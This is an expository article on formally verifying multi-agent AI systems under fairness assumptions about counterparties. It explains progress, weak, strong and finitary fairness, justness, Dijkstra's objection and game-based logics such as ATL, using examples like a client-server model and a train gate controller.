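# Verifying multi-agent AI systems under fairness assumptions about other agents

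## Uncontrolled choices, infinite runs and what fairness means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a stated requirement. A proof covers every case allowed by a mathematical description of the system, called its model, while a test covers only the cases somebody thought of trying. The difference matters most when several programs run at once, because their steps can interleave in far more orders than anyone can try. Such programs can pass very careful scrutiny with their errors undetected, and Owicki and Lamport (1982) wrote of a "rather large body of sad experience" with them.

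Multi-agent AI systems have this problem and a further one. An agent that orders parts or negotiates a contract deals with other agents, programs and people whose choices it does not control, and whose workings its developers often cannot inspect. A proof about the agent must still state what these counterparties may do. The usual method lets them do anything the model permits, except for a few kinds of behaviour in which they neglect something forever. Computer scientists call these exclusions fairness assumptions. "Fairness" here is a technical term unrelated to bias or equal treatment.

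### States, runs and two kinds of requirement

In a simple example with two software agents, a client sends a request, a server sends an answer, and the cycle repeats. A model of this needs only two states: *idle*, when no request is outstanding, and *waiting*, when one is. Transitions are the steps between states. The transition "request" leads from idle to waiting, and "answer" leads back to idle. The server can also do other work while a request is outstanding, so a third transition, "other work", leads from waiting back to waiting.

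A run is one complete sequence of states and transitions from the starting state. In one run of this model, requests and answers alternate forever. In another, the server does other work three times before each answer. In a third, the client sends one request and the server does other work forever after. Although real machines do get switched off, the model uses infinite runs because servers aren't designed to have a last step, and because infinite runs can express "never" without an arbitrary end date.

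There are two main ways to prove something about all the runs of a model. In model checking, a program searches the states and either confirms the requirement or prints a counterexample, which is a run that breaks it. In theorem proving, a person or a proof assistant derives the requirement, often from an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every transition keeps true. For the client and server, one invariant is that the number of requests so far either equals the number of answers or is one more. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) extended this style of proof from single programs to several processes running together, in a form that a machine can check.

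The same paper introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness", which Lamport took from the theory of Petri nets, a diagrammatic model of concurrent systems. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the server sending an answer that nobody asked for. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. A single unrequested answer permanently refutes the safety property, but no finite wait can refute the liveness property, because the answer could still come at the next step.

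Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "An answer arrives within ten steps" is a safety property because ten steps without an answer violate it. Most real requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "the client gets exactly one answer" means at most one (safety) and at least one (liveness). Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining Liveness* that every property of runs can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

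### Choices the agent does not control

So far the model does not record which transitions belong to the client and which belong to the server. The client's developers have to mark this to verify the client alone. *TempoBench* (2025) describes a common arrangement for systems that keep interacting with their surroundings. The environment (everything outside the verified system) sets the inputs, the system sets the outputs, and the two take turns forever.

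In *Reactive Temporal Logic*, van Glabbeek (2020) divides responsibility between a system and its environment by marking which transitions the environment can block by failing to cooperate. His example is a scheduler with two clients. Each client may send requests but never has to. Once the scheduler has a request, it must eventually grant it, and van Glabbeek assumes that no client can prevent the grant. The modeller decides which actions are blockable, and two sensible people could decide differently.

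A requirement counts as proved only if it holds on every run, whatever the uncontrolled choices are. This in effect treats the counterparties as adversaries, but it doesn't require any assumptions about their motives. Any real server will produce some of the runs in the model, so a proof about all of them covers that server, whether it is honest, buggy or driven by a language model whose next output nobody can predict.

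The proof covers only the behaviors included in the model. If the server in the model can only answer or do other work, but the real server can also send a malformed message that crashes the client, the proof does not apply to the real server.

Adversarial choice works very well for safety and badly for liveness. Consider again the run in which the server does other work forever. It is a legitimate run of the model, so "every request gets an answer" is false, and the counterexample takes one line to write down. The same thing happens to almost every liveness property that needs the counterparty's help even once. What survives is what the client can do alone, such as giving up: "every request leads to an answer or a timeout" does not depend on the server. (Even this needs an assumption that the computer eventually runs the client's timeout code.)

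Spronck, Luttik and Willemse (2024), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae*, illustrate the problem with a coffee machine. A user places an order and either pays by card or switches the machine to cash and pays that way. The machine then brews one or more cups and delivers them. The requirement that every order leads to a delivery fails on two kinds of infinite run. In one, the machine keeps brewing cups for a single order forever, which Spronck and colleagues call an impossible scenario. In the other, the user switches between card and cash forever without paying, which reveals a problem with the user but little about the machine. One could change the model or the requirement by hand to exclude each such run, but they warn that this can easily introduce errors, and they prefer general rules for which runs count as realistic.

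It is reasonable to assume that a coffee machine's user won't dither forever. The same fairness assumption works mathematically for an AI agent facing a stranger's AI agent, but it is harder to justify there, because a counterparty that stalls may be exactly the one to worry about.

### Progress

The weakest assumption, called progress, is that a system able to take a step eventually takes one. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) illustrate the need for it in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* with a program of two instructions, x := 1 followed by y := 3. The program has three potential runs: it executes both instructions, stops after the first, or never starts. If all three count, "y eventually equals 3" is false. Progress rules out the last two because they stop in a state where another step is possible. Van Glabbeek and Höfner remark that no interesting liveness property holds without this assumption,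 and that authors often make it without saying so.

When a system interacts with an environment, the progress assumption must allow it to stay forever in a state where every possible step needs the environment's cooperation. Van Glabbeek's example is a vending machine that alternately accepts a coin and produces a pretzel. Under plain progress, it is true that a pretzel follows every coin and that a coin follows every pretzel. The second statement is absurd because it requires customers to keep buying pretzels. If the modeller declares the coin blockable and the pretzel not, the first statement stays true and the second becomes false.

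Van Glabbeek therefore attaches two labels to every verdict, one listing the actions that the environment may block and one naming the assumption about runs. He calls the list of blockable actions "a disclaimer on the wrapping". A positive verdict is stronger when the environment may block more actions and when the assumption about runs is weaker.

Progress does nothing about the stalling server. A server that does other work forever is taking steps all the time.

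### Weak, strong and unconditional fairness

Fairness assumptions discard infinite runs of that sort. Verifiers state these assumptions exactly in temporal logic, a notation for facts that change along a run. The formula G p ("always p") is true at a point in a run if p holds at that point and at every later one. F p ("eventually p") is true if p holds at that point or at some later one. The server's obligation is written G(request ⇒ F answer), meaning that whenever there is a request, there is eventually an answer.

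When the operators are combined, GF p means that at every point p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often. FG p means that from some point on, p always holds.

An option, such as the server answering, is "available" in the states where it can happen and "taken" at the moments when it does.

| Assumption | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak fairness | If the option stays available without interruption from some point on, it happens infinitely often | FG available ⇒ GF taken |
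| Strong fairness | If the option is available infinitely often, even with interruptions, it happens infinitely often | GF available ⇒ GF taken |
| Unconditional fairness | The option happens infinitely often, whatever is available | GF taken |

*Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* (2015) writes weak fairness differently, with a formula of the shape G(G available ⇒ F taken), meaning that whenever the option will stay available forever, it eventually happens. The two versions are equivalent. At any point of the run, "G available ⇒ F taken" means that the option is unavailable or happens, either then or later. Requiring this at every point means that the option is unavailable infinitely often or happens infinitely often, which is equivalent to FG available ⇒ GF taken.

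For a given option, unconditional fairness implies strong fairness, which implies weak fairness. A stronger assumption rules out more runs, so it makes more liveness properties provable but is harder to justify.

Unconditional fairness needs the most care because it can constrain more than the agent it names. Suppose a verifier assumes that the server answers infinitely often. The server can only answer requests, so the assumption also rules out every run in which the client stops asking. If the model includes a crash from which the server never recovers, the assumption rules out every run with such a crash, and a proof that relies on it doesn't cover those crashes.

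Van Glabbeek and Höfner treat this as a disqualifying fault. They require any fairness assumption to be feasible, meaning that every finite beginning of a run has some fair continuation. Weak and strong fairness are feasible whenever each state offers at most countably many options. The proof constructs a fair continuation by adding options to a queue as they become available and, at each step, taking the earliest one in the queue that is currently possible. Every option that keeps becoming possible is eventually taken.

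Feasibility also explains why safety proofs can ignore fairness. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so within a finite beginning of the run. If the fairness assumption is feasible, this beginning can be extended to a fair run, which breaks the property too. A safety property that holds on all fair runs therefore holds on all runs.

### Two small programs

Two examples from van Glabbeek and Höfner separate weak fairness from strong. In the first, two threads share a variable y.

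```
y starts at 1
thread A:  y := 0
thread B:  while y > 0 do y := y + 1
```

Thread B tests and increments y in a single indivisible step, so thread A cannot act between the test and the increment. The requirement is that y eventually equals 0. Progress does not guarantee this, because B can increment y forever while A never gets a turn. Weak fairness excludes this run, because A's instruction y := 0 is available in every state but never happens. Every other run reaches y := 0, so the requirement holds under weak fairness. Assuming strong fairness instead does not change the result.

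The proof gives no bound on how long this takes. A run in which B increments y a billion times before A moves is still fair.

The second program controls access to a resource that only one process may use at a time. The part of a process that uses the resource is its critical section. The shared variable y acts as a semaphore, a counter that determines whether a process can enter its critical section or must wait.

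```
y starts at 1
left and right each repeat:
  1. wait until y > 0, then set y := y - 1   (one indivisible step)
  2. critical section
  3. y := y + 1
```

The safety property, that the two processes are never inside at the same time, holds without any fairness assumption. If n is the number of processes inside, then y + n = 1 at the start. Entering lowers y by one and raises n by one, and leaving does the reverse, so the sum stays 1. Since y never drops below 0, n never exceeds 1.

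The liveness property is that the left process eventually executes its critical section. Suppose the right process repeatedly enters and leaves its critical section forever, always taking the semaphore before the left process does. The left process can enter whenever y is 1, but y becomes 0 each time the right process enters. Because the left process never stays able to enter, this run satisfies weak fairness even though the left process starves. Strong fairness excludes the run because the left process is able to enter infinitely often but never does. Once the left process has taken the semaphore, the right process cannot move, so progress alone ensures that the left process reaches its critical section.

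The client and server example can need either weak or strong fairness, depending on how we model the same real server. In the model above, the server can answer at every moment while a request is waiting, so weak fairness is enough. If we split "other work" into a start and a finish, and the server can't answer in between, its option to answer repeatedly disappears and returns, like the left process's option to enter. The proof then needs strong fairness.

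The coffee machine example is just as sensitive to labelling. On the run where the user switches between card and cash forever, each payment method is available only in every other state, so weak fairness permits the run and strong fairness excludes it. If the modeller names both payments "pay", some payment is always available, and weak fairness excludes the run too. Even strong fairness with respect to named actions permits the run where the machine brews forever and the customer never gets any coffee. This is because the model uses the name "brew" both for the step that brews another cup and for the step that brews the last one, and brewing happens infinitely often on that run.

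An assumption of strong fairness is therefore incomplete until it specifies the list of options it applies to. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call these options tasks, and define each task as a set of transitions. Much of the variety in the literature comes from different ways of choosing the tasks. Van Glabbeek and Höfner also doubt that fairness is a reasonable default, and propose a weaker assumption, justness, instead.

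### What a proof under fairness is worth

These definitions don't measure how well anyone is treated. A server with two clients could answer the first at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and the second at nearly all the remaining steps. The first client's share would shrink towards zero, but the server would still be strongly fair to it because it would get infinitely many answers. Anyone who wants equal shares, or service within a minute, has to specify that separately.

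Van Glabbeek and Höfner distinguish two roles for fairness. In a specification, it is a requirement on the builders, for example to make a server whose unfair runs cannot occur. In a verification, it is an assumption about a system that already exists. A company that builds both the client and the server can require the server to be fair and then check that its engineers met the requirement, but a company that builds only the client has no server engineers to impose it on. For the counterparties in a multi-agent system, fairness is usually an assumption.

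A liveness proof that assumes fairness gives a conditional guarantee, such as "if the run is fair, then every request gets an answer". If the run is unfair, the statement is still true but of no use to the client. As van Glabbeek and Höfner put it, "all bets are off", and the proof does not guarantee even a late or partial answer. They do find such a result useful, because it shows that the design has no flaw other than its reliance on fairness. If a client gets no answer in a system with such a proof, and the model was accurate, then the fairness assumption failed, and the developers need not look for a mistake in the client's logic.

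The safety half of the proof does not use the fairness assumption, so the client never receives an answer it did not request, even if the server stalls forever.

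## How fairness assumptions differ and whether they can be tested

A developer whose client waits in vain must find out which fairness assumption the proof used before blaming it. The literature contains more than a dozen such assumptions, and they exclude different runs. The client's logs can never show that a counterparty broke one of the usual ones, and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much this matters.

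### One template for many notions

Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe most fairness notions using two choices. The first is a rule for picking tasks, the sets of transitions that a run must not neglect. The second is whether to use the weak or the strong formula. Six rules are common, which gives twelve notions.

One of their small systems, retold here as a negotiation, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Two agents, Left and Right, can each revise their own draft of a contract at any time. They can also sign, which takes both of them at once and ends the negotiation. The liveness property is that they eventually sign. A run in which Left and Right take turns revising forever would violate it.

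| Rule | What forms one task | Does it exclude endless revising? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | All transitions with the same name | Yes |
| Transitions | Each single transition | Yes |
| Instructions | All transitions that use a given instruction of the program | Yes |
| Synchronisations | All transitions that combine exactly the same instructions | Yes |
| Groups of components | All transitions that involve exactly the same agents | Yes |
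| Components | All transitions that involve a given agent | No |

Fairness of components permits the run because Left's task contains every step that Left takes part in, including revising. Both agents act infinitely often, so neither counts as neglected. Under the other five rules, signing is a separate task. Signing is always available but never happens, so even the weak formula excludes the run.

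Two of the five positive answers depend on how the modeller describes the system. As with the coffee machine, fairness of actions permits the run if the model gives every step the same name. Fairness of transitions depends on which states the model distinguishes. If the model numbers the drafts without limit, signing versions 7 and 4 is a different transition from signing versions 8 and 4. Each of these transitions is available only for a while, so fairness of transitions no longer excludes the run, although the agents behave as before.

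A modeller can also pick the tasks by hand. For example, a model might let a buyer browse forever without paying, but require a seller who has taken the money to deliver eventually. The modeller can express this by declaring "deliver" a task and leaving "pay" out. A general rule would not distinguish between the two actions, and would probably force the buyer to pay as well.

All twelve notions include progress. Among the strong versions, for programs with finitely many instructions, fairness of components is weaker than fairness of instructions and fairness of groups, which are both weaker than fairness of synchronisations. Fairness of actions and fairness of transitions do not fit into this order, because each excludes some runs that the other notions permit and permits some that they exclude.

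In a system with finitely many states, however, strong fairness of transitions is as strong as any feasible assumption can be. Under it, a liveness property holds exactly when the good outcome stays reachable from every state that the system can get into. If the good outcome does stay reachable, the argument that it happens is short. An infinite run through finitely many states visits some state infinitely often, and from that state a shortest route leads to the good outcome. The first transition on the route is available infinitely often, so the run must take it infinitely often, which brings the run infinitely often to a state one step closer. Repeating the argument leads all the way to the good outcome. (On such systems, treating every choice as random proves the same liveness properties.)

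This assumption simplifies model checking, because the checker only has to test reachability. But it is implausibly strong when applied to people or AI agents, since it means that anything that always remains possible will eventually happen.

Sometimes neither weak nor strong fairness fits. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves customers at three windows. She cannot start on another customer while serving one, so nobody's service is continuously available, and weak fairness permits her to serve window 1 forever. Strong fairness forbids that, but it also rules out a clerk who simply goes round the windows in turn. The customers at window 3 might always arrive just after she starts on window 1 and leave just before she finishes at window 2. She could then serve them every time she finishes at window 1, which happens infinitely often, but she always goes to window 2 next and never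 serves them.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner think that such customers have only themselves to blame. They propose "strong weak fairness", which protects only those who keep waiting:

(FG requested ∧ GF available) ⇒ GF taken

If a request is always pending from some point on, and the response is available infinitely often, then the response happens infinitely often. A client that keeps cancelling and resending its request is in the same position as the customers at window 3 and has no such guarantee. The weaker promise also needs much less memory. A strongly fair clerk with n windows needs at least n! memory states, while a clerk who serves the windows in turn needs only n. For ten windows, that is at least 3,628,800 states compared with 10.

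### Bart, Cataline and justness

Van Glabbeek and Höfner's main objection applies to all of these notions. In their example, Bob constantly tries to phone Alice, who at every moment can either pick up or do something else, such as eat an apple. Every fairness notion above guarantees that they will eventually talk, even though Alice may be avoiding Bob. Assuming fairness means assuming that anyone who tries often enough will succeed, and they see "nothing in our understanding of the physical universe" that supports this. They conclude that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default.

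Fairness assumptions are reasonable in some cases. The alternating bit protocol sends messages over an unreliable channel and resends each one until an acknowledgement arrives. If the channel may lose every copy forever, no protocol of this kind can be correct, and a verifier who insists on that possibility can't go on to look for other mistakes. It is reasonable to assume that a noisy wire eventually lets a message through. But a person can decide never to answer the phone, and an AI agent that acts for somebody else is more like that person than like the wire.

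Their alternative is justness, which *Justness* (van Glabbeek, 2019) explains with two examples. In the first, Bart wants a beer at a bar with no queue, but he competes for the barman, who may keep serving other customers. In the second, Alice is in London, making one phone call after another, while Cataline is in Paris and wants to eat a croissant, which she can do without anyone else.

| Assumption | Is Bart sure of his beer? | Is Cataline sure of her croissant? |
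|---|---|---|
| Progress | No | Only if the model leaves Alice out |
| Justness | No | Yes |
| Weak or strong fairness | Yes | Yes |

Progress does not guarantee that Cataline eats her croissant, because it only requires the system as a whole to keep moving, and Alice's phone calls are enough for that. Justness also requires that once a step is available, at least one of the components it needs eventually takes part in some step. The croissant needs only Cataline, who has nothing else to do, so justness guarantees that she eats it. It does not guarantee the beer, which also needs the barman, because he can satisfy justness by serving somebody else.

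If "Bart gets a beer" is a task, weak fairness guarantees that Bart will eventually get one, because the barman is always able to serve him. Van Glabbeek considers this guarantee false, since Bart might never get a drink in a real bar where customers don't queue.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner define justness exactly by listing, for each transition, the components it needs and the components it affects. Suppose a transition t that the environment cannot block is available at some point in a run. The run is just only if a later transition, possibly t itself, affects a component that t needs. This requirement applies even if t is available only for a moment, whereas fairness requires something only if an option stays available forever or is available infinitely often.

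The two sets can differ. A driver who looks at a red traffic light needs the light but does not affect it, so any number of drivers can look at it without interfering with each other.

The modeller still has to decide what each step needs. In the earlier program, one thread tries to set y to 0 while another keeps incrementing y. If a thread can write to memory at any time, justness is enough to ensure that the first thread eventually sets y to 0. If a write requires sole use of the memory, the second thread can block the first forever, and justness does not rule this out.

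The server can stall forever without violating justness, because answering the client requires the server, and "other work" keeps it busy. The client's timeout requires only the client, so justness guarantees that it happens. Progress alone does not guarantee this, because the server's activity satisfies progress even if the client never runs its timeout code.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner say that ordinary implementations almost always satisfy justness, and that the correctness arguments for famous mutual exclusion algorithms implicitly rely on it. Spronck and colleagues also find justness easier to justify than fairness. But much less can be proved by assuming only justness. An agent can count only on what it can do alone when its counterparty may prefer to do something else.

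### Criteria for a reasonable assumption

Many liveness properties need a counterparty's help, so verifiers still use fairness assumptions and need a way to choose between them. Apt, Francez and Katz (1988), in *Appraising fairness in languages for distributed programming*, proposed three criteria for this choice: feasibility, equivalence robustness and liveness enhancement.

The one essential property of a fairness assumption is feasibility, which requires that every finite partial run can be extended to a fair one. A scheduler picks steps one at a time, without information about the future. If the assumption is not feasible, the scheduler can pick only legal steps and still reach a point where no fair continuation exists.

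Equal treatment, the rule that all options available infinitely often must be taken equally often, fails this test. Apt and colleagues apply it to the following program.

```
x starts at 1
repeat forever, choosing either option when it is available:
  option 1 (always available):                  x := x + 1
  option 2 (only when x is divisible by 3):     x := x + 1
```

Option 2 is available at one step in three. Even a scheduler that takes it every time must take option 1 twice as often, so no run of the program satisfies the rule.

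Feasibility also limits what may count as a task. Imagine an agent that outputs 0 or 1 at every step, in a model whose state records all output so far. If any set of transitions could be a task, every run would have its own task "depart from this run". That task is always available on the run but never happens, so no run is fair. Van Glabbeek and Höfner use an example of this kind to explain why a notion of fairness can't treat every set of transitions as a task.

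Lamport (2000) argues in *Fairness and Hyperfairness* that machine closure is the only language-independent definition that separates fairness from liveness in general. In a later note on the paper, he describes machine closure as essentially the feasibility condition of Apt, Francez and Katz, applied to a single specification instead of a whole programming language.

Equivalence robustness concerns the order of unrelated events. If two runs differ only in the order of steps that have nothing to do with each other, both should be fair or both unfair. Strong fairness often fails here, as an example from van Glabbeek and Höfner shows. Left and Right each keep starting and finishing private jobs, and they can meet only when both are idle. In one run, the following sequence repeats:

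Left starts, Right starts, Left finishes, Right finishes.

Both are idle at the end of each round. If meeting is a task, it is available infinitely often and never happens, so the run is unfair. In another run, Left starts a job, and then this sequence repeats:

Right starts, Left finishes, Left starts, Right finishes.

Now one of them is always busy, so a meeting is never possible and the run is fair. Yet each agent does the same things in the same order as before. Apt and colleagues object that fairness would then depend on the relative speeds of the processors or on where the observer is. For agents on different machines, whether a run counts as fair could depend on which machine's clock timestamped the log.

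A fairness assumption meets the liveness enhancement criterion if at least one program has a liveness property under the assumption that it lacks without it. An assumption that fails this criterion complicates proofs without adding any liveness properties.

Apt and colleagues tested six notions on CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a language in which processes communicate in pairs by acting at the same time. All six were feasible, but only strong fairness of processes also met the other two criteria. None of the weak notions enhanced liveness, and the remaining strong ones depended on the order of unrelated steps. When they allowed joint actions by three or more processes, no notion met all three criteria, because some processes can "conspire" so that an action involving others is never available often enough.

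Some of these failures come from restrictions on the language. In van Glabbeek and Höfner's richer setting, all the weak and strong notions of fairness enhance liveness. They add several criteria, including whether an assumption is typically warranted in real systems, which only progress and justness satisfy.

### Dijkstra's void obligation

None of these criteria covers whether anyone could detect a breach of fairness. Dijkstra (1987), in *Position paper on "fairness"*, thought this question decisive. His example is a short program, given here in plainer notation.

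```
b := true
while b is true, do one of these:
  print(0)
  print(1) and set b := false
```

If the scheduler is fair, it eventually picks the second option, so the program prints some finite number of zeros, then a one, and stops. Dijkstra accepts this as mathematics but objects to a programming language definition guaranteeing it, because the definition is a contract between the programmer and the implementer.

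Dijkstra calls an obligation void if nobody can detect a failure to meet it. A promise to think of someone three times a week is void in this sense. He imagines an implementer who cheats in two ways. The first implementation always prints a one immediately. When the customer complains about never seeing a zero, the implementer blames bad luck. This implementation keeps the contract, which allows there to be no zeros. After more complaints, the implementer delivers a second version that prints zeros forever. This version breaks the contract, but the customer can never prove it, because the one might still come after any number of zeros.

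Dijkstra compares this with a roulette wheel. Enough spins can show that a wheel is very probably biased, and a court could act on that probability. Fairness assumptions don't specify probabilities, so even this kind of evidence is unavailable. He concludes that fairness is an unworkable notion and "can be ignored with impunity".

Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would make termination meaningless, because watching a program for a finite time can't refute the claim that it eventually stops. Lamport also wrote a parody, *EWD 1013*, presented as an early draft of Dijkstra's paper with "termination" in place of "fairness".

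Dijkstra's premise is correct and follows from feasibility. Feasibility means that every finite partial run can still become fair, so anyone who requires it must accept that no finite log of behaviour within the model can refute the fairness assumption.

Dijkstra's conclusion is harder to defend. Schneider and Lamport's reply shows that anyone who calls a requirement meaningless because no finite observation can refute it must say the same of termination and "every request gets an answer". Dijkstra might have accepted this, at least for contracts. A customer who buys a program that will stop "eventually" can never prove a breach, so an enforceable contract would need a deadline.

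The analogy with termination is also imperfect, because we can watch a program terminate but can't confirm by watching that something happens infinitely often. For a server with an endless stream of requests, logs can't be used to confirm or refute fairness.

But Dijkstra's customer only looks at the output. Anyone who reads the second implementation will see that it contains no instruction to print a one, and engineers who have a scheduler's code can prove it fair the same way they prove termination. The objection is therefore strongest for black boxes, and another company's AI agent is usually a black box. Its users cannot tell from its messages whether it is slow or will never answer.

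Lamport later wrote that the reply had left out the real argument for fairness, which is that it is useful for reasoning about concurrent systems. That is a good reason to assume fairness in a proof, but it is no reason to believe that a particular counterparty is fair.

### Adding a bound

A deadline makes fairness testable. Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, define two bounded versions, for a fixed whole number k:

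- A run is weakly k-bounded if no option stays available for more than k consecutive positions without happening.
- A run is strongly k-bounded if every stretch of the run in which an option is available k times also contains a moment at which it happens.

In Dijkstra's program, a weak bound of k allows at most k zeros before the one. The implementation that prints zeros forever breaks the contract at zero number k + 1, and the customer can take the printout to court. (The implementation that never prints a zero is still within its rights. A customer who wants zeros has to ask for them.)

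Choosing k is difficult. For any k, some fair scheduler exceeds the bound, so the proof does not cover it. A bound can also be too small for any scheduler to meet. If ten clients are always waiting and the server answers one at each step, some client must wait through nine consecutive positions, so no scheduler satisfies a weak bound of eight.

Alur and Henzinger therefore propose finitary fairness, which requires only that some bound exists for each run. The bound can differ from run to run, and nobody has to know it. The server described earlier, which answers its first client at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, is strongly fair but not finitarily fair, because the gaps between answers grow without limit.

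One justification for finitary fairness is that any fair scheduler with finite memory must obey some bound on how many times in a row it passes over an always-available option. Suppose a scheduler has k internal states and passes over such an option more than k times in a row. It must return to an earlier state during that stretch, so it could repeat the same loop forever without picking the option, which means it isn't fair. In systems with several processors, finitary weak fairness is equivalent to assuming that every kind of step has a minimum and maximum duration, both unknown.

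Some guarantees can be proved only under the stronger assumption, finitary fairness. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that under standard fairness, no method can guarantee that separate processes agree on a value if one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger give a method that works under finitary fairness no matter how many processes fail. For programs with finitely many states, however, both assumptions give the same verdict on every temporal-logic requirement, so a model checker needs no new algorithm.

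Finitary fairness excludes some reasonable agents. A scheduler that tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between two options is fair with probability 1, but the wait for each option is bounded with probability 0, because longer and longer streaks of heads keep turning up. The same is true of an agent that samples its next move at random. Finitary fairness also fails when the speeds of two processors drift apart without limit.

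| Version of weak fairness | Can a finite log refute it? | Counterparties that it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | None that are weakly fair |
| Finitary (some unknown bound) | No | Random choosers, and any whose delays keep growing |
| k-bounded (fixed, known bound) | Yes | Also any that are fair but slower than k |

Finitary fairness does not meet Dijkstra's objection that fairness cannot be tested, because it leaves the bound unspecified, and any finite delay in a log is compatible with a larger bound. Only a fixed bound can be tested, and the log must show when an option was available as well as when it was taken. A client's log records that a request was outstanding and that no answer came, but information about whether the server was able to answer is usually available only inside the server. A deadline that runs from the request avoids this problem, though it also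 counts a late answer as a violation when the server could not have prevented the delay.

A safety proof can depend on a fixed bound, although safety properties do not depend on feasible fairness assumptions. A fixed bound is not feasible because a run that has already exceeded it cannot satisfy it, whatever happens later. For example, a developer might prove that a client's buffer never overflows because the server always answers within k steps. If the server takes longer, the proof no longer holds.

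## Proofs about games: what a group of agents can force when the others are fair

The proofs so far require a property to hold on every run, or on every fair run, regardless of whose choices would make it fail. This is too strict for an agent that can choose its own moves. Suppose a buyer can always accept a good offer, but the model also lets it refuse forever. "The buyer eventually gets the goods" is then false on some run, but only because the buyer keeps refusing. It is more useful to ask whether the buyer has a strategy that gets it the goods whatever the other agents do.

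Asking what a group of agents can force turns verification into a game. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a language for such questions, called ATL, and showed how to answer them assuming the other players are fair.

### Forcing and cooperating

ATL describes concurrent game structures, which have finitely many states and players and list the moves that each player has in each state. At every step each player chooses a move, and their moves together determine the next state. A player with nothing to decide has a single move. If only one player has a real choice in each state, the game is turn-based.

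A strategy tells a player which move to make, given the sequence of states so far. A group of players, or coalition, can force a property if its members have strategies that make the property true whatever the other players do. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p means that coalition A can force p to happen eventually, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G p means that it can keep p true forever. The older question of whether p happens on every run is the case where the coalition is empty.

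Older logics can also express that p happens on some run, which is much weaker than being able to force it. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a memory protocol for the Gigamax, a multiprocessor machine. The requirement was that no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The formal version was that, from every reachable state, some run leads to the processor reading the cell and some run leads to it writing. This would be true even if the processor needed help from all the others each time. The ATL version, that the processor can force a read and can force a write, guarantees access even if the others don't help.

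If a group of agents can force an outcome, it can also do so when the system becomes part of a larger one, whereas an outcome that was merely possible may become impossible because a new component can fail to take an action it requires.

What agents can force also depends on who sees what before choosing, and the runs alone do not show this. In an example from Alur and colleagues, an agent sets a variable x at each step while its environment sets a variable y. In one version the environment chooses y without seeing the new x, and in the other it sees x first. Both versions have exactly the same runs, but only in the second can the environment keep x and y equal forever. A seller who sees the buyer's bid before naming a price has a similar advantage, and a perfect record of past bids and prices might not show that the seller saw the bid first.

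When players move simultaneously, there may be a property that a coalition cannot force and the remaining players cannot prevent. Suppose two players each pick 1 or 2, and p becomes true if they pick the same number. The first player cannot force p to be true, and the second cannot force it to be false. This never happens in turn-based games, where either the coalition can force the property or the remaining players can force its opposite.

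### The train and the gate controller

Alur and colleagues' main example is a turn-based game between a train and the controller of a gate at a railroad crossing.

| State | Who chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Train | Stay outside, or request entry (go to Requesting) |
| Requesting | Controller | Grant (go to Permitted), deny (go to Outside), or delay (stay in Requesting) |
| Permitted | Train | Enter (go to Inside), or give up the permission (go to Outside) |
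| Inside | Controller | Keep the gate closed to new requests (stay in Inside), or reopen it (go to Outside) |

The table shows that the controller can keep the train out as long as the train has no permission, but can never make it enter. The controller and the train together can get the train in. Once the train is inside, the controller can force it out at the next step.

The train cannot force entry from Outside. It must request entry or stay outside forever, and once it has requested, the controller can delay forever.

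Fairness can exclude that run. In Alur and colleagues' definition, a fairness constraint consists of one player and, for each state, a set of that player's moves, which may be empty. The constraint is available in states where the set is not empty, and it is taken when the player makes a move in the set. Weak and strong fairness then have their usual meanings. For the controller's constraint, the set contains only "grant" in Requesting and is empty in every other state.

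Weak fairness rules out endless delay, because on that run "grant" stays available without interruption and never happens. But the controller has another way to keep the train out, which is to deny every request:

Outside, Requesting, Outside, Requesting, and so on.

Each denial sends the train back to Outside, where there is nothing to grant. "Grant" is therefore never continuously available, and the run is weakly fair. The train's only alternative is to stop asking, so it cannot force entry against a weakly fair controller.

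The train can guarantee that it gets in if the controller is strongly fair. Its strategy is to request whenever it is in Outside and to enter whenever it is in Permitted. Suppose it never got in. It would then be in Requesting infinitely often, because every denial leads to a new request and every delay leaves the old one in place. "Grant" would be available infinitely often, so the controller would have to choose it at some point, and the train would enter at the next step, which contradicts the supposition.

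The proof is sound, but it assumes a lot about another agent's decisions, as does the guarantee that Bob eventually reaches Alice by phone. Strong fairness assumes that every refusal is temporary, which excludes any controller whose policy is to always refuse.

As with the client and server, weak fairness could be enough in a different model, such as one where the controller keeps a denied request and can still grant it at any later step.

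### Each side answers for its own players

Each constraint names the player who has to meet it. In Fair ATL, the version of the logic with fairness, a coalition may use only strategies that satisfy the constraints on its own members, whatever the other players do. The coalition's property has to hold only on runs where the other players satisfy their own constraints.

The same constraint therefore helps the train and restricts the controller. With no fairness constraint, or with only weak fairness, the controller can force the train to stay out forever by denying every request. Under strong fairness, denying every request is not a permitted strategy, because if the train kept asking, the controller would break its own constraint.

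Alur and colleagues also use fairness constraints to describe agents that run at their own speeds. They add a player called the scheduler, which picks one of the other players at every step, and that player determines the next state. Each of the other players has a fairness constraint that requires the scheduler to pick that player infinitely often. Weak and strong fairness are equivalent here because the scheduler can always pick any of them.

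A fair scheduler guarantees every player turns but doesn't constrain how they use them. An example is Alur and colleagues' model of the sender in the alternating bit protocol. The sender transmits a message tagged 0 and waits. When the scheduler picks the environment, an acknowledgement arrives, tagged either 0 or 1. If the tag is 0, the sender moves on to a message tagged 1. If the tag is 1, it resends the old message. Fair scheduling ensures that a waiting sender eventually gets an acknowledgement, but every acknowledgement could be tagged 1, so the sender may repeat its first message forever.

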